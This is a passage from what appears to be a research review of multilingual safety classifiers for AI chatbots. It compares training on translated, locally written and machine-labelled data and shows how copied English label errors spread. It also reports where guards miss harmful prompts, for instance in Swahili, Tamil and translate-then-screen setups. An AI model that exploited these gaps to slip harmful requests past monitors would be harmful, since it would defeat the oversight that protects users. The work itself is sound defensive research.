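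Removing poor translations did not reliably help. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise them, filtered the data and retrained two of their guards. The guard built on Qwen got worse on most tests, while the one built on Ministral improved. The researchers suggest that messy translations may have prepared the Qwen guard for the messy text in the tests. The filter may also be to blame, since in a check it caught only 73% of bad translations, and 30% of the items it flagged were not bad. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

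The team also compared translated data with the real conversations. The table shows the results for the Qwen guard. The first two columns are F1 scores, and the last is the percentage of harmful items that the guard caught.

| Training data | PolyGuard's own test | Four other multilingual tests | Harmful items caught in a further set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
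| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

Real conversations worked about as well as translations on other teams' tests, although there were less than a third as many of them. The translations had a large advantage only on the test that came from the same dataset. However, GPT-4o had labelled both the real conversations and two of the four other tests, so on those two, the guard trained on conversations was scored against labels from the same model that had labelled its training data. The smallest PolyGuard model also did worse with conversations alone.

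None of these versions was trained only on English, so the experiment doesn't show how much of PolyGuard's performance comes from the translations and how much the underlying model would have transferred from English anyway.

### Thirteen languages standing in for a hundred

Translating a dataset into every language may be unnecessary if related languages can share training data. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a small guard for 100 languages from data in 13. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 and ran them through XLM-R, a model already trained on text in those languages. They averaged its internal states for each language and used the averages to sort the languages into eight clusters. They then picked one or two languages from each cluster, translated 30,000 labelled English examples into them and trained XLM-R on the result.

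The paper calls all 13 training languages high-resource, although they include Swahili. Bansal and Mishra also tested 11 languages outside the training data, which they class as low-resource, including Hausa, Javanese, Sinhala and Thai. The larger CREST model's average F1 score was 86 in English and between 83 and 86 in these languages.

Those small gaps are less reassuring than they seem, because all the tests behind them were machine-translated from English benchmarks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses Greek maths questions to show how this can mislead. The original model answered 95.6% of human-translated questions correctly but 90.7% of machine-translated ones. Versions trained on text from the same family of translation models did slightly better on the machine-translated questions. One of these versions appeared to beat the original model by 0.6 percentage points when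 those questions were included, but trailed it by 1.1 points on the human-translated questions alone. PolyGuard's developers reduced this risk by using different translators for training and testing.

The F1 scores also make it hard to tell how many harmless prompts CREST flags. Two of the six tests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. JBB-Behaviors has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so that guard would score 67. CREST scored 78 on it in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai.

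Cultural Kaleidoscope is a dataset about local norms that isn't a translation of an English benchmark. The larger CREST model scored 57 on it and the smaller one 69, while the best guard in the comparison scored 77. Bansal and Mishra see the weaker result as a sign of what they miss by relying on translation.

They also compared guards trained on related languages. In Assamese, a guard trained on translated Assamese scored 84.7, and one trained on translated Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored 86.1, slightly better than the Sindhi-trained guard's 85.6. Poor translations may have held back the Assamese and Sindhi guards, but a developer who can't afford better ones may gain little by adding Assamese or Sindhi translations of that quality to good Hindi data.

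### Refusal training without translated answers

Refusal training usually needs suitable answers as well as prompts, and in PolyGuard's data the translated answers were worse than the translated prompts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a model's English behaviour to train the same model in other languages.

The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a harmful request in both English and Bengali, with instructions to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student receives only the Bengali request. At each point in an answer, both assign a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. This method requires translated requests, but no written answers.

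Some tokens matter more than others, since the first few words often decide whether an answer is a refusal. The researchers therefore weight each token:

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

The teacher's certainty is close to 1 when one token is far more likely than the rest, and 0 when the 32 most likely tokens are equally likely. Suppose the certainty is 0.9 for the Bengali word for "sorry". If the student gives that word a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student gives it 90%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on places where the teacher would clearly refuse and the student would not.

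Qin and colleagues trained a student model with requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it in ten languages on MultiJail. The table shows the failure rate before and after training for the version of the method in which the student writes the practice answers. The training data included Bengali but not Swahili or Javanese.

| Model | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese | Average of ten languages |
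|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.0% → 2.2% | 69.5% → 4.1% | 39.4% → 5.1% | 21.2% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.2% → 3.8% | 94.9% → 67.6% | 19.7% → 16.8% | 21.7% → 10.0% |

The Llama results are much better than those of Shen and colleagues, who got a 10-point improvement in low-resource languages by training Llama 2 on translated safety data. The models and tests differ, but the method clearly extended refusals to languages outside its training data.

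Qwen3's results in Swahili look very poor mainly because the researchers count unusable answers as failures. When the teacher wrote the practice answers instead, the failure rate was 63.8%, with 57.1% of all answers unusable and 6.7% unsafe. The method can't teach a model to write Swahili.

This approach also depends on the model refusing well in the teacher's language. Grok was less safe in English than in Bengali in the Stanford study, so it would probably be a poor teacher in English. Bad translations of the requests can also weaken the training.

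Llama's score on a multilingual exam stayed at 48% after this training, whereas ordinary training on example answers cut it to 18%. That is an advantage, but the exam didn't measure whether the model now refuses more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Translated requests can also keep their American references, as some MultiJail prompts do. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) remove the words that make a request harmful, translate the remaining template and fill the gaps with harmful, harmless or local details. This also makes a safety-trained translator less likely to refuse.

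One dataset contains more than a million prompts in 44 languages, all generated from 2,500 English prompts. Training on this data made models more resistant to attacks in multilingual tests and less likely to refuse harmless requests. However, safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some examples labeled harmless could teach a model to answer requests it should decline.

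On HarmBench, requests with local details succeeded less often than plain translations against seven of the eight models tested. The comparison is imperfect because only some templates had suitable local details, but it suggests that unfamiliar local references can't explain all of a chat model's failures outside English.

### When translated data made a classifier worse

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case against automatic translation. The paper describes a filter of the same name that Singapore's government uses for text in English, Chinese, Malay and, to a lesser extent, Tamil. The filter's training data consists mostly of comments from Singaporean forums, many in Singlish. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to translate this data into Malay and Tamil, then compared several versions of the filter on three Tamil tests. The table gives their F1 scores.

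| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and English (final model) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish, translated Malay and translated Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

On RabakBench, the final model scored 66.5 and the version with translated data scored 23.1. This comparison overstates the harm from translation, because the final model's data was also 15% English examples and the translated version had none. Comparing the translated version with the Singlish-only one better isolates the effect of translation. Adding translated data lowered the score by 27.8 points on RabakBench, 9.1 on SGHateCheck and 6.9 on SGToxicGuard. The rest of the gap between the final model and the translated version is already present in the Singlish-only version. On SGToxicGuard, that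 is 41.5 of the 48.4 points.

The way LionGuard 2 processes text helps explain how English examples could improve its results in Tamil more than Tamil examples do. An OpenAI model first converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier then labels the embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings even in different languages, so an accurately labelled English insult can help the classifier recognise a Tamil one.

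Badly translated training data can make a classifier worse. Tan and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o mini's translations by hand and concluded that they often lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. If a translated comment is no longer insulting but keeps the label "unsafe", a classifier trained on it learns to flag harmless Tamil.

LionGuard 2's design probably made this worse. The OpenAI model stays fixed, so extra Tamil examples can't improve how it represents Tamil. They can only change the small classifier on top, which also handles the other languages. PolyGuard's training adjusted the language model itself, so it could learn more from its translations.

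The result is therefore strong evidence against translating slang and insults with a small general-purpose model, but weaker evidence against training a larger guard on plainly worded requests translated by a translator built for the language. PolyGuard can't show whether that would work in Tamil or Malay, because it was not trained on either.

Real local text helped LionGuard 2 much more than public English datasets did. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for the English datasets alone and 81.5 for both. Most of the project's tests use Singaporean language, so local text should have an advantage. Still, the final training set has 26,207 texts, compared with PolyGuard's 1.91 million.

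### Writing new examples for a region

Developers can also generate examples directly in the target language. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, did this for the languages in their earlier Southeast Asian benchmark. For each example, they specified a country, a cultural topic and a type of prompt, and gave a language model guidelines and the persona of a resident of that country. The model wrote the prompt in English or a local language, and it and three other models wrote responses.

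A language model judged each example ten times on a five-step scale from safe to harmful, and the average determined its label. Removing mismatched and repetitive examples left 870,000 per language. The data is machine-made, but native speakers reviewed 3,200 examples and found that about 80% were good, 12% had correct labels but awkward writing, and 8% were poor. Most of the poor ones were in Burmese, where the model sometimes mixed in Thai and English.

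The table compares the largest SEA-Guard model with guards that don't use this data. The scores are AUPRC for prompts on the Southeast Asian benchmark. "Local languages" is the average across the seven languages other than English.

| Guard | General harms: English | General harms: local languages | Local taboos: English | Local taboos: local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 95.9 | 93.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
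| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.8 | 91.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 93.8 | 88.3 | 49.9 | 41.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 55.4 | 44.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 86.0 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 59.4 |

SEA-Guard has the smallest gap between English and the local languages on general harms, although its examples focus on cultural topics. Its advantage over PolyGuard is largest on local taboos, at almost 21 points in the local languages. LionGuard 2 has real local data, but only from Singapore, and it scored only 41.9 there, so local data from one country doesn't necessarily help with its neighbours' taboos.

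Much of PolyGuard's disadvantage may come from having only one local language, Thai, in its training data. SEA-Guard also has a larger underlying model and several times as much data, and some of the same researchers built both SEA-Guard and the benchmark. ShieldGemma, which is more than twice SEA-Guard's size, nearly matches it on local taboos without SEA-Guard's training data. The results support writing local examples, but they don't show how much better those are than the same number of good translations.

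In preliminary tests, Tasawong and colleagues found that adding general safety data improved SEA-Guard on general harms but made it worse on cultural ones. A company running a Thai chatbot may therefore need to choose its mix of safety data based on which harms it most wants to catch.

### Translating the message before screening it

An operator could translate each Swahili message into English and screen the translation instead of training the guard on Swahili. The best recent evidence comes from a different task, sorting messages by what the user wants, such as setting an alarm. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial services that do this. An application acts on a service's answer if the service's confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise passes the message to a person.

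The researchers sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages. Among requests that a service interpreted correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Translating the non-English requests into English with GPT-5.4 mini reduced the gap to 0.8–1.4 points. One service acted on 36% of Swahili requests before translation and 58% after, almost the same as in English.

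These requests were originally written in English, so translation might only have recovered the original wording. But 82% of the translations differed from the original, and the improvement remained when the researchers excluded exact matches. They also tested requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Machine translation into English raised average accuracy by 5 to 22 points, depending on the service.

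Translation narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for errors in 5% of automatic decisions, the services still decided 7 to 14 percentage points more of the English requests automatically, down from 17 to 19 points before translation. After translation, Khmer had the lowest share of automatic decisions on all three services.

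A safety guard could benefit in the same way if its scores are too low outside English. But low confidence in this study sends a request to a person, whereas a low harm score from a guard lets a dangerous message through. Translation also preserves a general topic more easily than a threat or insult, as the Tamil translations showed.

Few studies have tested this directly on guards, and their results are less encouraging. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system that detects the language, translates the message into English and then classifies it. It was right 70% of the time on more than 65,000 items in 132 languages. That figure doesn't show whether translating helped, because there is no version without translation to compare it with.

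In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, X-Guard's AUPRC on prompts about local topics fell from 97.0 in English to 86.1 in the local languages. If they ran the whole system, including its translator, the classifier read English in both cases, so translation probably caused much of the loss. Qwen3Guard 8B, which reads the original text, fell only from 98.7 to 98.0.

Bansal and Mishra's results are slightly more positive. The larger CREST model scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, a safety dataset in Indian languages, and 84.9 on an English translation of it. This 3-point gain is useful, but a guard that already handles a language well may gain nothing from translation.

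Translation also adds a model call, with its cost and delay, to every message that needs it. Checking the chatbot's answers in English requires another call. Language detection may fail on code-switched or romanised messages, and a safety-trained translator may refuse harmful text or soften it. An operator could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but softened text would reach the guard looking harmless.

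The larger risk for a stack is that every guard reading the translation inherits the translator's mistakes. Suppose the translator removes the signs of harm from a share t of harmful messages, and two guards then miss those messages completely. On the other messages, each guard misses 5% independently:

joint miss rate = t + (1 − t) × 0.05 × 0.05

In the earlier example, each guard independently missed 40% of harmful prompts in the weaker language, so 16% got past both. The table compares that arrangement with two others. In the last column, one guard reads the translation and the other reads the original, and their errors are again independent.

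| Harm lost in translation | Both read the original | Both read the translation | One reads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of messages | 16% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 20% of messages | 16% | 20.2% | 9.6% |

With a good translator, both translation arrangements work far better than screening only the original. But adding a third guard that reads the same translation would barely help, because translation errors cause nearly all the remaining misses. With a poor translator, translating for both guards is worse than not translating.

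In this example, keeping one guard on the original text adds almost nothing to the joint miss rate if the translator is good, and halves it if the translator is poor. The real benefit would be smaller if the translator and the original-language guard fail on the same messages, which is likely in a language where both had little training data. Blocking a message whenever either guard flags it would also block more harmless messages.

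## Do translated and machine-made labels copy English errors?

Label projection copies English errors because each translation keeps its English label, and usually nobody judges it again. Most developers filter their translated data, but their filters mainly detect differences between the English text and the translation, so a label that was wrong in English can pass most of them. The effect on finished guards is less certain because researchers have measured disagreement over English labels far more often than its consequences in other languages.

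### Four kinds of label error

A *copied mistake* is a wrong English label that is carried over to every translation. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is about closing a computer program. If an annotator marks it unsafe, the Thai and Swahili versions get the same wrong label, however good the translation.

A *translation error* changes a sentence's meaning so that the label that was correct in English no longer fits. "How do I shoot a wedding on a small budget?" is a safe question about photography. If the translator chooses a verb that means firing a gun, the translation sounds like a threat but keeps the label "safe". The MultiJail request to hot-wire a car became a harmless request to warm one but kept the label "unsafe".

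A *cultural mismatch* can occur even when the translation is perfect. "How can I bring in chewing gum to sell in my shop?" is an ordinary question in Malaysia. Singapore bans the import of most chewing gum, so someone who asks the same question in Malay there is asking for help breaking the law. No single label for the Malay version is right in both countries.

A *missing harm* is one that the English dataset doesn't cover, so there is no label to copy. For example, Thai law punishes insults to the monarchy, so the operator of a Thai chatbot may want to catch requests for rude limericks about the king. If an English dataset doesn't include such requests, translating it won't add them.

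### How 80 mistakes become 1,360

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 English items, 80 of them with wrong labels. Translating it into 16 more languages and copying the labels gives 17,000 items, 1,360 of them (80 × 17) with wrong labels. The error rate is still 8%, and all 1,360 errors come from the same 80 mistakes.

More data usually dilutes labelling mistakes because they fall on different examples. If 17 people had each labelled one of the 17 versions of a request, each with an independent 8% chance of error, the chance that most of the labels were wrong would be about two in a million. When one label is copied to all 17 versions, a mistake in that label makes every version wrong.

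| How the labels were made | Wrong labels out of 17,000 | Requests (of 1,000) with a wrong label in most languages |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from English, 8% wrong | 1,360 | 80 |
| Made separately, 8% wrong | 1,360 | Fewer than 1 |
| Made separately, 15% wrong | 2,550 | Fewer than 1 |

A guard that treats translations as similar would probably learn more from the last row than from the first, even though the last row has nearly twice as many wrong labels. The calculation assumes that the 17 people make independent mistakes. If they all follow the same flawed instructions, they will repeat some of the same errors.

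A test drawn from the same English source as the training data can reward a guard for copying labeling errors. Suppose the annotators wrongly marked every joke about men as harmful, and such jokes make up 8% of both the training data and the test. A guard that has learned this rule scores 100%, while a guard that judges every item correctly scores 92% in all 17 languages. This happens only when the errors follow a pattern. A guard can't predict random errors on new items, so if the same share of labels were wrong at random, both guards would score about 92%.

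Real guards have an advantage on their own projects' tests. *CultureGuard* compared its final guard with the Qwen-based PolyGuard on both projects' test sets, in nine languages. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Test | CultureGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard's prompts | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| CultureGuard's responses | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| PolyGuard's prompts | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| PolyGuard's responses | 72.9 | 74.2 |

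Kumar and colleagues found a similar advantage within PolyGuard, where training on translations helped mainly on the project's own test.

Shared labelling habits could explain these results, but so could shared topics and writing style. Neither comparison shows that a guard learned wrong labels. For PolyGuard, GPT-4 assigned many of the English training labels, while three people voted on each test label, so the two sets may contain different mistakes.

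### How often are the English labels wrong?

*WildGuard*, whose data PolyGuard translated, reports an audit of 500 items. GPT-4's labels matched a vote of human annotators 92% of the time for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful responses and 95% for refusals. The 8% disagreement on prompts happens to match the example above, but disagreement on responses was much higher, at 18%.

The WildGuard team kept 35,642 prompt–response pairs from the batch that GPT-4 had labelled. If the 18% disagreement on responses held for all of them, people would vote against about 6,400 of the English labels. Copying those 6,400 into PolyGuard's 17 languages would produce about 109,000 disputed labels. This is only a rough extrapolation, because Kumar and colleagues had other models review the English labels before copying them.

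In that review, the Llama model that settled disagreements between Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o tended to flag harm, so the final labels listed more kinds of harm than either of those two had assigned. Projecting these labels onto 16 other languages carried the same bias into their data.

People also disagree about what is harmful. On WildGuard's test set, chance-corrected agreement among the three annotators was 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses. Some apparent errors are requests on which careful people differ.

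In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) studied the hardest English prompts in WildGuard's data. They trained a group of classifiers and selected the prompts that the group gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. New annotators wrote down what they thought the user wanted, then labelled the prompt. Their labels matched the originals for 72% of the 1,275 prompts and differed mainly on adversarial ones.

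The team chose difficult prompts, 70% of them adversarial, so the 28% disagreement is not the error rate for the whole dataset. But reliable labels matter most for a guard on prompts like these. Asking annotators to think about intent may also have changed their standard, and they agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.55).

Guard developers who review their own models' mistakes often conclude that the benchmark's labels are wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 failures on English tests, judged against HaloGuard's own written policies. The reviewers decided that the label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), including one where a request for a joke about men was labelled harmful. They rejected the label for 77% of the "harmful" prompts that HaloGuard had let through, but only 3% of the "safe" prompts it had blocked.

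*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard, describes the opposite problem. Its developers thought that many of the prompts labelled safe that their guard had blocked were arguably harmful. Both teams examined only the cases where their guard's output differed from the benchmark label, so neither could find errors that the guard and the benchmark shared.

Many of these disputes are about definitions. *CourtGuard* (2026) traced many changed verdicts on WildGuard items to differences between rulebooks, such as how they treat information with both harmful and legitimate uses. A response that refuses and then helps anyway is also hard to classify when a system must give one overall verdict.

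In *Aegis2.0* (2025), the English dataset behind both CultureGuard and the MrGuard guard discussed below, annotators marked 3,840 of 29,048 items (13%) as "Needs Caution". The developers counted all of these as safe when they trained their own models, but another team could reasonably have counted them as unsafe. Projection applies whichever rule a team chooses to every language, including those whose speakers might have chosen differently.

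### What the filters can catch

Like CultureGuard and HaloGuard, *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) and Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describe checks on translated labels. The middle column of the table follows from how each check works.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard: compares labels before and after back-translation | Translation errors | Average F1 rose by 1.1 points with quality filtering |
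| CultureGuard: jury labels culturally adapted items | Cultural mismatches and copied mistakes, in adapted items only | Average F1 rose by 1.1 points with adaptation |
| HaloGuard: model checks that the request keeps its intent | Translation errors, in harmful items only | Rejected 29 of 30 accurate Amharic translations |
| MrGuard: model labels the translation again | Translation errors and some copied mistakes | Label changed in at most 1% to 34% of rated items, depending on language and wording |
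| YuFeng-XGuard: verifier compares parallel pairs | Translation errors | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard: model relabels all sources | Some copied mistakes | About 10% of the data affected |

None of these checks can find a missing harm, because a filter can only remove items that are already in the dataset.

CultureGuard translates each item with Google Translate and then back into English. An English guard labels the original and the back-translation, and CultureGuard keeps the item if those two labels match. If the dataset wrongly marks the Python question as unsafe and the guard labels both English versions safe, the guard's labels match and the item stays in the training data with its wrong label.

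Back-translation can also hide a translation error. If "shoot a wedding" becomes a phrase about firing a gun, the second translation may turn it back into "shoot a wedding", so the filter misses the error. Developers also trained the filtering guard on Aegis 2.0, the dataset whose translations it checks. If the guard learned a mistaken rule there, it will probably apply that rule to both versions.

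For items tied to a culture, CultureGuard uses one language model to rewrite the English text with local names, places and customs. A jury of four models then labels the result, and the item stays only if a majority agrees with the original label. If the chewing-gum question were rewritten for Singapore and the jury knew the law, it would label the question unsafe instead of safe, and CultureGuard would discard the item. This would keep a wrong label out of the dataset, but the guard would never train on a request whose answer depends on the country. *CultureGuard* acknowledges that the method may miss harms specific to a culture, because it works on English text with a fixed list of categories.

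The improvement from quality filtering is also weak evidence that the filter removes wrong labels. Half of the 1.1-point gain comes from one test, XSafety. Most of the rest comes from three other sets that consist largely of harmful or toxic prompts, where a guard can score higher just by flagging more. The four scores from CultureGuard's and PolyGuard's tests, which include many safe items, changed by −0.6 to +0.9 points.

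HaloGuard's developers deliberately copy English labels to translated prompts. They generate each harmful English prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic, and they consider the resulting labels cleaner than any they could produce by relabelling in 46 languages. In their Amharic trial, a language model was supposed to reject translations that had lost their harmful intent, but it rejected 29 of 30 that manual review found accurate. The trial was small, but relabelling with a model that reads Amharic this badly would clearly be worse than copying.

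The developers then switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The remaining filters for those languages detect translators' refusals and repetitive text, so a translation that looks accurate but has the wrong meaning can pass. In the other languages, the check covers only harmful prompts, because the developers reasoned that a harmless request is still harmless when softened. It therefore misses translations that make a harmless request sound dangerous, as in the wedding example.

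For MrGuard, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to translate the prompts and then label the translations. They discarded any item whose new label differed from the original. This can stop mistakes in the original labels from being copied, but a model that misinterprets a phrase while translating may misinterpret it again while labelling.

They also asked one native speaker each of Arabic, Chinese and Russian to rate a sample of 100 sentences. A sentence scored 0 if its safety label had changed, 1 if the label survived but most of the meaning had changed, and 2 if both survived. The paper gives only average scores, but these set a limit on how many labels changed:

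largest possible share of changed labels = 1 − (average score ÷ 2)

An average of 1.98 allows at most 1%. The table gives the averages, with these limits in brackets.

| Version of the prompt | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 (1%) | 1.75 (12.5%) | 1.90 (5%) |
| Localised version | 1.67 (16.5%) | 1.73 (13.5%) | 1.91 (4.5%) |
| Version that is hard to translate | 1.32 (34%) | 1.58 (21%) | 1.75 (12.5%) |

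The true share could be zero in every cell, because a mix of ones and twos could produce the same averages. Still, the hardest versions scored lowest in all three languages, so copying a label is riskiest where the wording sounds most local. The raters saw the English label and judged only whether the translation preserved it, so they could not report copied mistakes.

MrGuard's test results can't settle this question either. Yang and colleagues treated every prompt in three of the five test sets as unsafe, so a guard that had learned to flag too much would score well on those three.

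For YuFeng-XGuard, Alibaba translated BeaverTails, an English set of questions and answers, into 25 languages. A verifier model compared the labels of each parallel pair, and the team removed mismatches and kept the original labels for the rest. Separately, a model relabelled data from all the project's sources under one set of categories, and the team dropped some of the items whose label had flipped. These amounted to about 10% of the data. The figure includes English as well as translated items, and it mixes mistakes with differences between the original datasets' rules, so it doesn't measure how often English mistakes were copied.

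### Does a different English source make a test independent?

HaloGuard's developers tested their guard outside English on PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard's test set. The smaller HaloGuard had an F1 score of 86.1 and the larger one 88.0, compared with 83.8 to 87.1 for the three PolyGuard models. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that the test is independent because it shares no English source with the guard's training data. Both are translations, but language models wrote HaloGuard's English prompts from its policies, while PolyGuard's came from WildGuard.

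The argument is partly right. Different systems translated HaloGuard's training data and the test, so a translation error in the training data is unlikely to recur in the test. Different annotators also set the labels, so the test has some chance of exposing copied mistakes. But both datasets began in English, so neither is likely to include the limerick about the Thai king, and a guard that would miss it scores no lower on the test.

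The sources also partly overlap. HaloGuard's list of outside material includes 49,550 WildGuard records, which the developers used as models for realistic phrasing and as difficult examples. They say they used only the training portions of such datasets, so the test items probably didn't leak. But the guard's training data imitated the style of WildGuard's prompts, so the test is not entirely new to it.

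The developers also point out that a separate internal evaluation gave the same 86.1, but the two are almost certainly one evaluation. PolyGuardPrompts covers English, three East Asian languages, Hindi, Arabic, ten European languages and Thai. Weighting the internal scores for each language group by those numbers gives:

(87.1 + 3 × 86.4 + 66.2 + 85.9 + 10 × 89.8 + 66.6) ÷ 17 = 86.1

The same calculation for the larger guard gives its score of 88.0. If this is right, the match confirms nothing, and the "Indic" score covers only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" score only Thai. The seven African languages in the training data do not appear in these results.

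In those two weak groups, the smaller guard flagged 68.5% and 62.7% of safe prompts, compared with 22.1% in English. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, but their own data don't support this. Harmful prompts make up 25.4% of the East Asian data, less than in either weak group, yet the guard flagged only 22.5% of safe East Asian prompts. The cause might be bad translations or labels, or the underlying model's weakness in those languages.

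The English results also call for some caution, because the smaller guard scored 95.9 on WildGuard's own test but 87.1 on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts, which comes from that test. A different threshold or Kumar and colleagues' changes to the labels could explain the difference.

### The same labels in several guards

English labels can pass from one guard to another. PolyGuard's labels derive from WildGuard's data, and PolyGuard is one of the four models on CultureGuard's jury. CultureGuard and MrGuard both start from Aegis 2.0, and HaloGuard's outside material includes 30,006 records from it. If a company used PolyGuard to check prompts and CultureGuard to check responses, a mistaken rule in WildGuard's labels could have influenced both guards, even though they come from different organisations.

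If both guards learned the rule, they would tend to miss the same prompts, which would raise the stack's joint miss rate. This is an inference, because none of these projects tested it directly by changing a set of English labels, retraining two guards on the translations and counting the prompts that both then missed.

There is better evidence that a systematic flaw in translated data can change a guard's behaviour. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The guard then flagged harmless text in other scripts with near certainty, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". It had learned to associate those scripts with harm, even though the individual labels were not at fault. The LionGuard 2 filter's developers trained it on translated insults, and its poor Tamil results also suggest that flaws in translated data can affect a guard.

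### What speakers of the languages find

Kumar and colleagues' human check mainly tested for translation errors. The annotators labelled both the English texts and the translations afresh, so comparing their votes with the dataset's labels would have shown how often labelling mistakes were copied from English into the translations. However, the paper reports only how well the annotators agreed with one another and across languages.

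The check was also poorly suited to finding cultural mismatches, because annotators had to be fluent in the language but didn't need to have grown up with it. A fluent speaker from elsewhere can judge whether a Thai translation is accurate without knowing what people in Thailand find offensive. Only 10 of the 191 annotators described themselves as Asian, although the check covered Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

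Labels that a model makes directly for the new text can't copy a particular English mistake, but they can contain other errors. Safety experts disputed about a third of the harmless labels in the dataset by Neuwinger and colleagues. Machine labels can also depend on English indirectly. For part of YuFeng-XGuard's data, the developers prompted the labelling model to translate the text into a language with more data before judging it. This may help the model understand Swahili, for example, but it can lose the same local meaning as an ordinary translation.

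### The case for copying labels

Many harms mean much the same everywhere. CultureGuard's developers class a request for steps to rob a house as general, and few Hindi or Thai speakers would call it safe. For requests like this, a correct English label and an accurate translation are enough to label the translated version correctly.

Copied labels also keep the standard consistent across languages. If separate teams label the Thai and English versions of a test, a guard's scores may differ only because the teams had different standards. Using the same labels makes the comparison cleaner, but it can't show whether the standard suits Thai speakers.

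Cost is a strong argument too. Kumar and colleagues paid annotators $12 an hour. If each judgement took a minute, paying three people at that rate to label each of PolyGuard's roughly 1.39 million translated training examples would cost about $830,000. Those labels would also be noisy, since annotators in the same project often disagreed about what was harmful.

Copying makes some mistakes easier to fix. In the example with 80 wrong labels, reviewing 1,000 English items would be enough to correct all 1,360 errors. A developer could do that first, then pay local speakers to label the items most likely to be judged differently between countries and to write items that English speakers didn't think of. CultureGuard already uses a language model to pick out items tied to a culture, and the model's choices matched GPT-4o's 95% of the time. But a model could miss a question about chewing gum, which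 has no obvious cultural reference, so local speakers would also need to check some of the items it classifies as universal.
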